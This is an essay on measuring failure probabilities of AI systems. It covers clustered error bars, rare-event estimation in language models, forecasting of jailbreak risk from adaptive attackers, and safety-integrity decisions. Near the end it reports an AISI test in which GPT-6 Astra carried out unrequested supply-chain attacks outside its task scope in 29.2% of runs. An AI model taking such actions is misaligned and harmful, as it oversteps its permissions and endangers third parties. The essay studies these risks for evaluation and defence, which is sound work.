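Statisticians have a standard correction for test results that come in related groups, or clusters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language models. With s_ic as the score on question i in cluster c and s̄ as the average of all n scores, the clustered standard error is

√[Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²]/n.

The formula adds the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If the model tends to get all questions in a cluster right or all of them wrong, the deviations in that cluster have the same sign and the standard error grows. If the questions are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

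Miller compared the two on Anthropic models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error relative to ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (the same problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

A ratio of 3.05 means that the 9,622 questions in DROP are only about as informative as 1,030 independent ones. The HIP-LLM experiment also uses RACE-H and treats its questions as independent. If the ratio for RACE-H is similar for the models tested there, this assumption makes the estimated sampling error about 10% too small.

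For Qwen's 70 runs on seven substances, the ordinary standard error is 0.059 and the clustered standard error is 0.187. The clustered error is √10 times larger because the ten runs on each substance gave identical results and so count as one observation.

Miller also shows why asking the same question repeatedly has limited value. The variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question/K)/n,

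where n is the number of questions and K is the number of answers to each. More answers reduce only the second term. If the success rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Ten answers to each of nine questions then give a standard error of 0.105, while one answer to each of 90 questions gives 0.053 for the same number of calls.

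Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many results are approximately normally distributed. In simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When the questions were few and clustered, neither the ordinary intervals nor the clustered ones were reliable. The standard error can also be zero when it clearly shouldn't be. Both formulas give 0 for GPT-5-mini because it had no failures, even though it was tested on only nine substances.

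Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for clustered data. In their simulations, each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around an overall average. HIP-LLM connects its groups in the same way, so it could treat each substance as its own small group, and the repeated runs would no longer count as independent tests of the system. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that automatically applies the clustered formula to repeated answers.

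HIP-LLM differs from these methods mainly in that it specifies usage shares explicitly and uses a set of priors. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise both Miller's approach and HiBayES, an earlier hierarchical method with a single prior, for implicitly assuming that the benchmark represents actual use.

### Are wide envelopes any use?

From an envelope of 0.048 to 0.407, a developer cannot tell whether the vote fails on one substance in 20 or on two in five. Much of the envelope's width comes from the default set of priors, some of which imply that most answers will be wrong. Few assessors would believe that about a current model reading a web page, so they might reasonably attribute the upper end to the method.

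With a broad enough set of priors, evidence may have no effect. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) derives a condition under which this happens. Errors in a usage log can create the problem. The imprecise Dirichlet model includes priors that make it almost certain that every input belongs to one group. If the labels are always correct, a single entry from another group refutes such a prior. But if any label might be wrong, however rarely, the entry could be a labelling error, and the range for the group's share stays at 0 to 1 however long the log is. Sorting substances by molecular size could have this effect, because it would sometimes put them in the wrong group.

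*More Agents, More Reliable?* replies that the width of the envelope shows where further testing is worthwhile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues add that the method lets assessors see how different prior beliefs would change the result. An assessor with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can therefore state them and get a narrower envelope.

The reply is convincing for the hazard pipeline, where the range could be narrowed only by counting the same few substances ten times. It is weaker if most of the width comes from priors that nobody holds, because more tests would then mainly rule out beliefs the assessor could have excluded at the start. Reporting the envelope for both the default set of priors and a narrower, justified set would show how much of the width comes from the priors.

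Testing more substances would help in either case, and it need not require more calls. The study made 90 calls to GPT-5-mini. If the model were called once for each of 59 randomly chosen substances and answered correctly every time, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability would be 5%.

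## Language-model failures too rare to sample

A few dozen tests can show that a failure probability is below 5%, but a popular language model handles so many messages that far smaller probabilities matter. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). If it failed on one message in 10 million, it would fail about 250 times a day.

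By the rule of three, it takes 30 million queries without a failure to show that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10 million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries. At that rate, a test set of 1,000 queries would have a 99.99% chance of showing no failures.

### The prompt and the answer

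Which prompt arrives is random, and so is the answer if the model samples its words. Let r(x) be the probability that the model's answer to prompt x is a failure. The failure probability is the average of r(x) over the input distribution:

p = Σ D(x) r(x).

Very different models can have the same p. Suppose model A always fails on one prompt in 10 million and never on the others, while model B has a one-in-10-million chance of failing on any prompt. Both will fail 100 times in a billion queries, on average. But a tester who samples millions of answers to one ordinary prompt will learn nothing about model A's failures, and a tester who always takes the model's most likely answer will probably never see model B fail.

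Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, and Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, vary only the prompt. Their models always output the highest-scoring word, so r(x) is either 0 or 1. Liu et al. and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* instead fix a prompt and estimate its r(x). Jones et al. and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) account for randomness in both the prompt and the output. They estimate r(x) for many prompts and use the results to forecast the risk from new ones.

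### Small models with known probabilities

Checking an estimate of a rare event's probability requires knowing the true probability, so Wu and Hilton chose models small enough to run billions of times. The models are transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one, two or four layers. Each input is a string of 21 to 34 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) drawn independently from one of eight specified distributions, such as English words weighted by frequency or fragments of Python code. The rare event is a harmless one in which the model ranks a particular token as the most likely to come next.

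For each model and input distribution, "Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" measured token probabilities on about 4.3 billion random inputs and picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method then had only about 65,000 runs, in which plain sampling would usually never produce the target token.

Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the target, then use importance sampling to correct the estimate for that search. One raises the probability of tokens that tend to increase the target's score, treating each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk that replaces one token at a time, so it can find tokens that increase the score only in combination.

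The other two methods extrapolate from *activations*, the numbers that a network computes internally, and don't need to find an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other recombines activations:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the activations just before the output.
2. Split each set of activations into a part that points in a direction favouring the target and a remainder.
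3. Combine every such part with every remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations.
4. Calculate the share of these that would produce the target.

This squares the number of samples at little cost, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p with the loss

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so they replaced every estimate with a·p̂^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss on the other target tokens. They also reported squared errors of the logarithms, which are converted in the last column below to the typical factor by which the estimates were wrong.

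| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | factor of 14 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | factor of 12 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | factor of 9 |
| Input search, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | factor of 7 |
| Input search, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | factor of 5 |

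The constant guess replaces plain sampling, which would return zero for nearly every target. Input search performs best, and the random walk becomes more accurate than the simpler search on larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. But even after a correction that uses the true probabilities, the random walk's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of five.

Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because a search fails when inputs that trigger the event are too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a given code is practically impossible, but estimating the code's probability is easy, since the codes behave like random numbers. So far, though, the recombination method remains less accurate than input search. Its accuracy improved with many more samples but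 levelled off, which points to an error in the independence assumption.

The experiments are also far from real use. The inputs are sequences of unrelated tokens, and the failure is a single output token, which a developer could block, whereas harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens.

### Scoring an estimate of zero

Parulekar and Liu object that the correction needs the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. It also hides complete misses, because when a search finds no suitable input and returns zero, the correction turns that zero into a positive number before scoring.

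Their alternative loss is

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero. The exponent α sets the relative penalty for estimates that are too low. Setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives Wu and Hilton's loss, while α = 1.5 penalises estimates that are ten times too low and ten times too high about equally. Scoring still requires the true probabilities, but they no longer change the estimates.

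Parulekar and Liu also propose applying multi-level splitting to activations instead of inputs. The method first fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from random inputs, then moves in stages towards activations that produce the target. They tested it on the same models and input distributions.

The ranking depends on α. With α = 1.5, splitting beats every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties with recombined activations on the two-layer model. With α = 2, recombined activations do better than splitting, because they tend to overestimate and this loss penalizes underestimates more heavily. The input searches often return zero for the rarest targets.

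Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from one target to another than those of the recombination method. Across the estimators, the standard deviation of these errors ranges from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or from a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. A small average error is therefore little help to someone who needs the probability of one particular failure.

Some of the measured error comes from the reference values. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four events, so the reference has a relative standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu find that this noise is too small to explain the differences between methods, though it affects the scores for the rarest targets. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification. Nobody has tested the method on models with more than four layers, and some of the activations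 it samples may not correspond to any real input.

### Rare answers to one prompt

Liu and colleagues' weighted-ensemble method uses the original model to generate many answers in parallel, pausing them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. The copying and dropping don't change each group's total weight, so the final estimate is right on average even if the grouping is poor.

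Liu and colleagues' main test used a small model that writes children's stories and a classifier that flags toxic ones. For one prompt, 1,048,576 ordinary samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to 13 toxic stories. One version of the method, with 14,336 samples per run, gave estimates that averaged 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs. They report a relative error of 1%.

That figure makes the method look much more accurate than it is. The standard deviation between runs was 2.07 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability itself. The average of 40 runs therefore has a standard error of about 26%, and the reference value has a standard error of about 28%, so agreement to within 1% is luck. A tester would normally have only one run, and most single runs probably give estimates that are too low, offset by a few that are far too high. This version needs roughly half as many samples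 as plain sampling.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, on harmful requests. For three categories of request, the average estimates were 14% to 26% off. But these failures had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, which plain sampling can easily measure. For the two more common failures, the estimates varied between runs at least as much as estimates from plain sampling with the same number of answers would.

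*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* covers much rarer events. The method trains a copy of the model to produce the failure more often, samples answers from the copy, and corrects for the change with importance weights. These weights are hard to keep stable because each is a product of one probability ratio per token. If the copy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the weight changes by a factor of about 14,000.

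The paper reports results for more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Each event has an independently estimated reference probability, and the lowest is about 10⁻⁹. For events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates fell within an average of 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16) of the reference.

If the true probability is 10⁻⁸, most estimates would therefore lie between 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. For a billion queries, most forecasts would fall between 0.6 and 160 failures, when the expected number is 10. This is still precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion failure from a one-in-a-million failure, and each estimate takes only 128 samples once the copy is trained. For events between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ in the paper's most easily checked setting, the method is on average more than 800 times as efficient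 as plain sampling, even with training included.

### From a few hundred prompts to many thousands

An accurate r(x) for one prompt does not show how risky other prompts are. Jones and colleagues estimate r(x) for a small test set and extrapolate to the riskiest prompt in a much larger set:

1. Draw between 100 and 1,000 test prompts from D and estimate r(x) for each.
2. Keep the ten prompts with the highest values.
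3. Plot the logarithm of the share of prompts that are at least as risky against −ln(−ln r), and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest r(x) among n prompts.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of r by the same factor. Suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 has r = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has r = 10⁻⁴. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is two-thirds. The forecast is then 10^(−2.67), or about 0.002, for 10,000 prompts and 10^(−1.78), or about 0.017, for 100,000. A model that almost never fails on a test set can therefore be forecast to fail about once in every 60 answers on some prompt in a larger set.

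The straight line comes from *extreme-value theory*, which shows that the largest values in big samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, partly by analogy with how language models improve during training. If the true pattern has a heavier tail, the forecasts will be too low.

In the main experiments, another language model wrote up to 100,000 prompts asking for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most tests, r(x) was the probability that the tested model gave one specific harmful sentence, or a keyword in it, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. The table compares the method's average errors with those of a simpler forecast, which fits a normal distribution to the −ln(−ln r) values of all the test prompts.

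| Quantity forecast | Error, straight line through the top ten | Error, simpler forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Highest r(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with r(x) above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one answer per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1.7 means a factor of 50. For the highest r(x), 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the 1.7 and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the highest r(x) in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler forecast.

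In a smaller experiment with a more realistic definition of failure, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Forecasts of the highest probability also had small errors, though such answers may not reflect how a model acts in open-ended tasks.

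In these tests, the larger set is at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test set. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend this far, since it takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but nobody has checked that the line stays straight there. The line also depends on just ten prompts, and the forecasts have no uncertainty estimates.

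*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* forecasts a related quantity, the probability that at least one of n new prompts has an r(x) above a threshold τ:

1 − Pr(r(X) ≤ τ)^n.

If one test prompt in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. The paper tests this approach on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, using 30% of the 7,725 prompts for evaluation and the rest as a stand-in for deployment. This is a fairly easy test, because the deployment set is just over twice as large as the evaluation set and paraphrases of the same query are likely to have similar risks.

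### If deployment prompts differ from test prompts

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not test what happens when the distributions differ. As with fog in the weather example, a rare kind of input can account for most of the failures. If p is 10⁻⁷, the expected number of failures in a billion queries is 100. If a new kind of prompt then grows to 0.01% of queries and the model fails on 1% of these prompts, p rises by 10⁻⁶ and the expected number of failures rises to 1,100.

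Test results from before the change would not reveal the problem. Even if people had already been using the new kind of prompt at that rate, a random test set of 1,000 prompts would have had a 90% chance of containing none. Weighting the results by usage solves this only if someone has identified the new kind of prompt and tested it separately.

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, and continuing to update the forecast after release. Monitoring the highest r(x) among incoming prompts could show that a failure is becoming more likely before it occurs. This would require estimating r(x) for real users' prompts, by repeated sampling or another method, which takes much more computation than answering each prompt once.

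### Errors that repeated runs do not reveal

When a failure has a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a large commercial model, plain sampling would require too many samples to provide a reference value. An interval based on repeated runs reflects only the errors that change from run to run.

With Parulekar and Liu's splitting method, repeated runs for the same target vary little compared with the errors across targets. Some estimates are far too low, especially for inputs made of random hexadecimal characters. Parulekar and Liu trace this to a poor fit in the tails of the assumed activation distribution. Because every run uses the same assumption, a tester without a reference value would get a narrow interval around a wrong estimate.

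Importance sampling can fail in the same way if it rarely produces one form of the failure. Liu and colleagues tested this by loosening the definition of a toxic story after sampling. The reference probability under the new definition was 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. Two importance-sampling methods set up for the original definition gave about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 60% too low, because they had rarely generated the milder stories that now counted. Weighted ensembles stayed within 15% because they sample from the original model.

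Errors in deciding what counts as a failure are even harder to detect. Many studies use another model to judge the answers. If the true failure probability is 10⁻⁷ but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a million, even a perfect sampling method will produce an estimate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is 11 times too high. Comparing this estimate with a reference from plain sampling won't reveal the error if the same judge was used for both.

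As with image classifiers, estimates can be checked against plain sampling only for the more common failures, and a method that is accurate for those may not be accurate for rarer ones. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the method that recombines activations overestimates most for the rarest targets. The upper limit from plain sampling helps only a little, because after 30 million random queries without a failure, an estimate of 10⁻⁹ could still be too low by a factor of nearly 100.

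### Users who search for failures

A distribution fitted to past usage can be a reasonable guide to ordinary users' future prompts, because these users aren't trying to make the model fail. But someone who wants a harmful answer will change the prompt after every refusal and keep what works. Their prompts depend on the model's answers and on what other people have discovered, so no fixed distribution D describes them.

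Models A and B both have failure probability p = 10⁻⁷, but they are not equally safe against such a user. Model A always fails on certain prompts, so anyone who finds one can reuse and share it. Model B has no weak prompts, so an attacker would need about 7 million attempts for an even chance of one failure. An attacker's chance of success depends on the highest r(x) they can reach. Even r = 0.01 is enough for someone who can keep trying, since 100 independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

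In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the prompts about dangerous substances come from limited attackers, who draw every prompt from the same generator and don't adapt. The researchers' forecasts could apply to a real attacker who does the same. They also used the method to decide which of two models should generate attack prompts on a fixed budget. It picked the better model in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the results differed by more than a factor of 100, it picked the better model in 79% of cases.

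Developers can search for failures by optimising prompts or retraining the model to misbehave. Jones and colleagues caution that such searches may find failures too rare to occur in use, and may miss others if developers try the wrong kind of attack. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that an attacker with a better method would also fail.

To look for catastrophic behaviour that a model shows only outside testing, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing an input distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability, then estimating p under it. But their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so if all 20-token prompts are equally likely, each has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. An estimate would have to be reliable at that level to rule out a single prompt that always triggers the behaviour, and the rarest events with reference values in these studies have probabilities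 of about 10⁻⁹.

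## Using an estimated failure probability in a decision

People often use an estimated failure probability p to decide whether to approve, buy or withdraw a system. Whether second-order uncertainty matters to them depends on how the losses from failures add up and whether they can change the decision later.

### The chance that the next use fails

For a single use, only the mean of an assessor's beliefs about p matters. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, ask how high this mean can be if the assessor states only that p is at most y with probability 1 − x. In the worst case, all the belief at or below y sits exactly at y, and all the doubt x sits at p = 1, which describes a system that always fails. The mean is then

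(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

If an assessor is 95% sure that p is at most 0.001, then x = 0.05 and y = 0.001. The chance that the next use fails can therefore be as high as 0.051, or 51 times the assessor's limit for p.

A uniform prior and 3,000 clean tests also give a 95% probability that p is below 0.001, but the chance that the next use fails is only 0.0003. The main difference from the worst case is where the remaining 5% of the probability lies. After 3,000 clean tests, the values of p above 0.001 average about 0.0013, because a system with a much higher p would almost certainly have failed a test. The 5% therefore adds only about 0.00007 (0.05 × 0.0013) to the chance of failure, compared with 0.05 in the worst case.

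Judged by the tests alone, the worst case is absurd, because a system that always fails could not have passed any of them. The bound makes more sense for doubts that the tests cannot reduce, such as whether the testers drew inputs from the wrong distribution or the program that scored the outputs had a fault. Suppose an assessor sees a 1% chance of such a mistake and has no idea what p would be in that case. The chance that the next use fails could then be as high as 0.0103, and ten times as many clean tests would lower this bound only to 0.0100. Conservative Bayesian inference gives much lower forecasts because it assumes that the tests are valid and uses them to update the worst prior.

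Under this bound, safety claims require very high confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues have seen engineers who needed to show that p is below 0.001 try to show that it is below 0.0001 instead, reasoning that strong belief in the stricter limit makes the looser one practically certain. To show that the chance of failure on the next use is below 0.001 even in the worst case, the engineers would have to be 99.91% sure of the stricter limit. For a requirement of 10⁻⁵, they would have to be more than 99.999% sure, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that experts would express that much confidence or be believed if they did.

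An assessor who can rule out the highest values of p gets a much smaller upper bound. If p is certainly no higher than 0.1, the 95% belief that p ≤ 0.001 gives a bound of 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.006. But the assessor then also has to justify the limit of 0.1, which must hold even if the tests were flawed.

It may be easier to reduce a 1% doubt about the tests than to measure it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, treat probability as one of four perspectives on the case for a system's safety, along with the logic of the argument, the objections to it and the risks that remain.

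### Targets for an average

Safety standards often set numerical limits on a failure probability. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related computer systems, defines *safety integrity levels*. For functions that a system needs only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the levels correspond to these bands:

| Level | Average probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
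| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

Because the limits apply to the mean value of p, an assessor's uncertainty can move a system into a worse level. Bloomfield and colleagues imagine an assessor who thinks the most likely value of p is 0.003, a value in level 2. They describe the assessor's beliefs with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail towards high values. If the assessor is about 67% sure that the system belongs in level 2 or better, the mean is 0.01, on the border with level 1. With narrower beliefs around the same most likely value, the mean is 0.004. Extra checks that narrow the assessor's beliefs can therefore improve the rating, even if they change neither the system nor the most likely value of p.

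In the same study, 12 experts judged a real safety function. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it belonged in level 2 or better, but their beliefs still implied a mean failure rate of about 0.01. This supports assessors' common practice of claiming one level less than the evidence suggests. At Sizewell B, doubts about how the protection system's software had been developed led to a claim ten times weaker.

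The 1998 edition of the standard, which Bloomfield and colleagues examined, was inconsistent about how confident an assessor should be. It required at least 70% confidence in data on hardware failures, gave examples with 95% and 99% for operating experience, and did not mention confidence in its part on software. Showing that p is below 0.01 takes 120 tests without a failure at 70% confidence, but 299 at 95% and 459 at 99%. After 120 such tests, a uniform prior gives p a posterior mean of 0.008, so the system only just qualifies for level 2.

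In aviation, engineers derive the target for a component from the harm its failure could cause. Pai starts from the rate that regulators allow for failures that slightly reduce safety margins, which is one in 1,000 flight hours on average. An earlier analysis of how component failures combine had allotted missed signs a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight. Pai halves this to get the target of 2 in 10,000 per sign, because an aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average. Since this target is also an average, a detector could meet it while missing every sign at an airport that accounts for one flight in 10,000.

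### Equal averages and different outcomes

The mean of p is not always enough for a decision when people use a system many times. Suppose one system is known to have a p of 0.0001. Another has a 1% chance of having a p of 0.01, and otherwise it never fails. The mean of p is 0.0001 for both systems.

| Over 10,000 uses | p is 0.0001 | p is 0.01 with probability 1%, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
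| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 1% |
| Usual number of failures, if there are any | 1 or 2 | about 100 |
| Standard deviation of the number of failures | 1 | 10 |

If every failure causes the same loss, the expected loss is the number of uses times the loss per failure times the mean of p. This is equal for both systems, so a decision-maker who cares only about expected loss, and who will not revise the decision later, has no reason to prefer either. Considering only expected loss is reasonable for an organisation that uses many unrelated systems and can bear the losses from an occasional bad one.

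The spread matters if failures become more expensive as they accumulate. If a repair team can handle ten failures at £1,000 each, and every further failure costs £5,000, the expected loss for the system with a known p is still about £1,000. For the uncertain system, it is 1% of £460,000, or £4,600. The same applies to a hospital that can treat only a few casualties at a time, or a company that would go bankrupt if it faced a hundred claims at once.

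In other cases the uncertain system is the better choice. If a single failure would end a project, a 1% chance of any failure is far better than a 63% chance. The uncertain system is also better if its owner can withdraw it after the first failure, because that failure proves that p is 0.01. Withdrawing it at that point reduces the expected number of failures from 1 to 0.01. When p is already known, a failure gives no new information about p and so no new reason to withdraw the system.

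This advantage depends on the first failure being tolerable and on noticing it quickly. If it takes 1,000 further uses to detect the first failure, the bad version of the system will fail about ten more times in the meantime, and the expected number of failures rises to 0.11.

Testing before release works in a similar way. A system with p = 0.01 has only a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. If the system with an uncertain p passes them, the probability that it is the bad version falls from 1% to about 0.05%, and the expected number of failures over 10,000 uses falls from 1 to about 0.05. The same tests would change neither figure for the system with a known p. An owner who still has time to run tests should therefore care about the spread, even if every failure is equally harmful.

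### When the better system depends on its use

A decision-maker often has to choose between two systems and may not need an accurate estimate of p for either. Suppose system 1 fails on 0.1% of common inputs and 5% of rare ones, while system 2 fails on 0.5% and 1% of each, respectively.

| Share of rare inputs | p for system 1 | p for system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0015 | 0.0051 |
| 20% | 0.0108 | 0.0060 |

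System 1 fails less than a third as often when rare inputs make up 1% of use, but almost twice as often when they make up 20%. To find where the ranking reverses, let w be the share of rare inputs. System 1 avoids 0.004 failures per common input and adds 0.04 per rare input, so the two are equal when

0.004(1 − w) = 0.04w,

which gives w = 1/11, or about 9.1%. A buyer who is sure that w is between 1% and 5% can choose system 1 without estimating w any more closely.

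If w is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, its mean is 10.5%, just above the reversal point, so System 2 has the lower expected failure probability (0.0055 compared with 0.0061). A buyer who learned w first could choose the better system in either case, which would lower the average to 0.0037. That would avoid about a third of the failures, so even an expensive usage survey could be worthwhile. If w were known to lie between 12% and 20%, the survey would not help with this choice, because no result could change it.

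The reversal point also depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. If a failure on a rare input does ten times as much harm as one on a common input, the systems have equal expected harm when rare inputs make up only about 1% of use.

### Model risk and weld inspection

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, propose a way to include such costs. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a British regulatory principle that requires people to reduce a risk until further reduction would be out of proportion to the benefit. They define *model risk* as the expected cost of using a model. For each true state s and each output m, multiply

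Pr(s) × Pr(m given s) × the cost of output m in state s,

and add up the results. The first factor comes from the operational profile and the second from tests.

In one example, a neural network examines X-ray images of welds for three kinds of defect: cracks, incomplete welds and porosity (small gas pockets). An inspector can check every image at £350 per image, the network can decide alone, or the network can screen the images and send only suspected cracks and incomplete welds to the inspector. The best option depends on the share of welds that are sound. If every defect is a crack, screening costs least when more than 87.2% of welds are sound. If every defect is porosity, which is less dangerous, the threshold is 82.4%.

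The published test results and costs show where the threshold for cracks comes from. The network classified 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound, and a uniform prior over the four possible outputs turns this into a 4.4% chance of such an error. Each undetected crack costs about £49,000 on average. Compared with checking every image, the mixed approach therefore costs about £2,090 more for each cracked weld. It saves about £306 for each sound one. With s as the share of sound welds, it is cheaper when

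306s > 2,090(1 − s),

or when s is above 87.2%.

This threshold is much too uncertain to justify its three digits. With only 64 cracked welds in the test, the 95% credible interval for the chance that the network calls a cracked weld sound runs from about 1% to 10%. The threshold would be about 61% at the lower end and 94% at the upper end. A builder who expects 99% of welds to be sound can still use the mixed approach, but one who expects 85% should consider testing the network on more cracked welds first.

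The example assumes that the inspector never makes a mistake, which Di Francesco and colleagues call unrealistic but chose as the hardest comparison for the network. A more serious problem is that the lowest expected cost is not quite what ALARP requires. Their calculation treats a pound saved on inspection as equal to a pound of expected damage. Under their definition of ALARP, a builder would have to pay for further inspection until the cost became disproportionate to the benefit. If the mixed approach were only slightly cheaper but let through more cracks, a regulator could still reasonably demand an inspector for every weld.

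### Agreeing on the operating conditions

Two honest testers can reach opposite verdicts on the same system if nobody has specified the operational profile. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The seller promises 90% accuracy. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs, measures 94% and accepts the system. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, measures 86% and rejects it. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the classifier's accuracy there would be 90.7%, just above the promised 90%.

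Wiesbrock proposes that buyers and developers write down the operating conditions as a probability model before testing. The model starts from an *ontology*, a structured list of everything that can occur, such as weather, signals and road crossings for an automatic train. The analyst adds the overall probability of each condition and how conditions depend on one another, for example that it tends to be warmer in summer. An algorithm then completes the model, so the analyst doesn't have to give a probability for every combination of conditions.

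Testers can draw representative test cases from the model, work out how many they need for a given target, and reweight old results if the conditions change. The customer can also use the model as a requirements document. That would settle the dispute between the two testers, because both would have to use the same mix of cats and dogs.

A written model would not guarantee that the mix of conditions was right, and the dependencies between conditions can matter as much as their overall shares. Suppose a train meets fog 5% of the time and darkness 30% of the time. If the two are independent, it meets both together 1.5% of the time, but with the same overall shares the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. If an obstacle detector fails on one in ten inputs in dark fog and never otherwise, the failure probability p could be anywhere from 0 to 0.005. With a written model, someone who has records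 from the actual railway line can at least see which assumption produced the answer and correct it.

### A rate of 29.2%

A single percentage can depend on many conditions, as a recent test of a language model shows. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether the model would take harmful actions that nobody had requested against targets outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed such an action in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for GPT-5.5.

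The 29.2% applies to D, a set of scenarios that AISI chose because trouble seemed plausible there. In every run described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model's task was a cybersecurity evaluation, and AISI was looking for behaviour of a kind that had occurred in recent incidents. Most people who use the model never give it a task like this, so the 29.2% is not the share of ordinary conversations in which it misbehaves.

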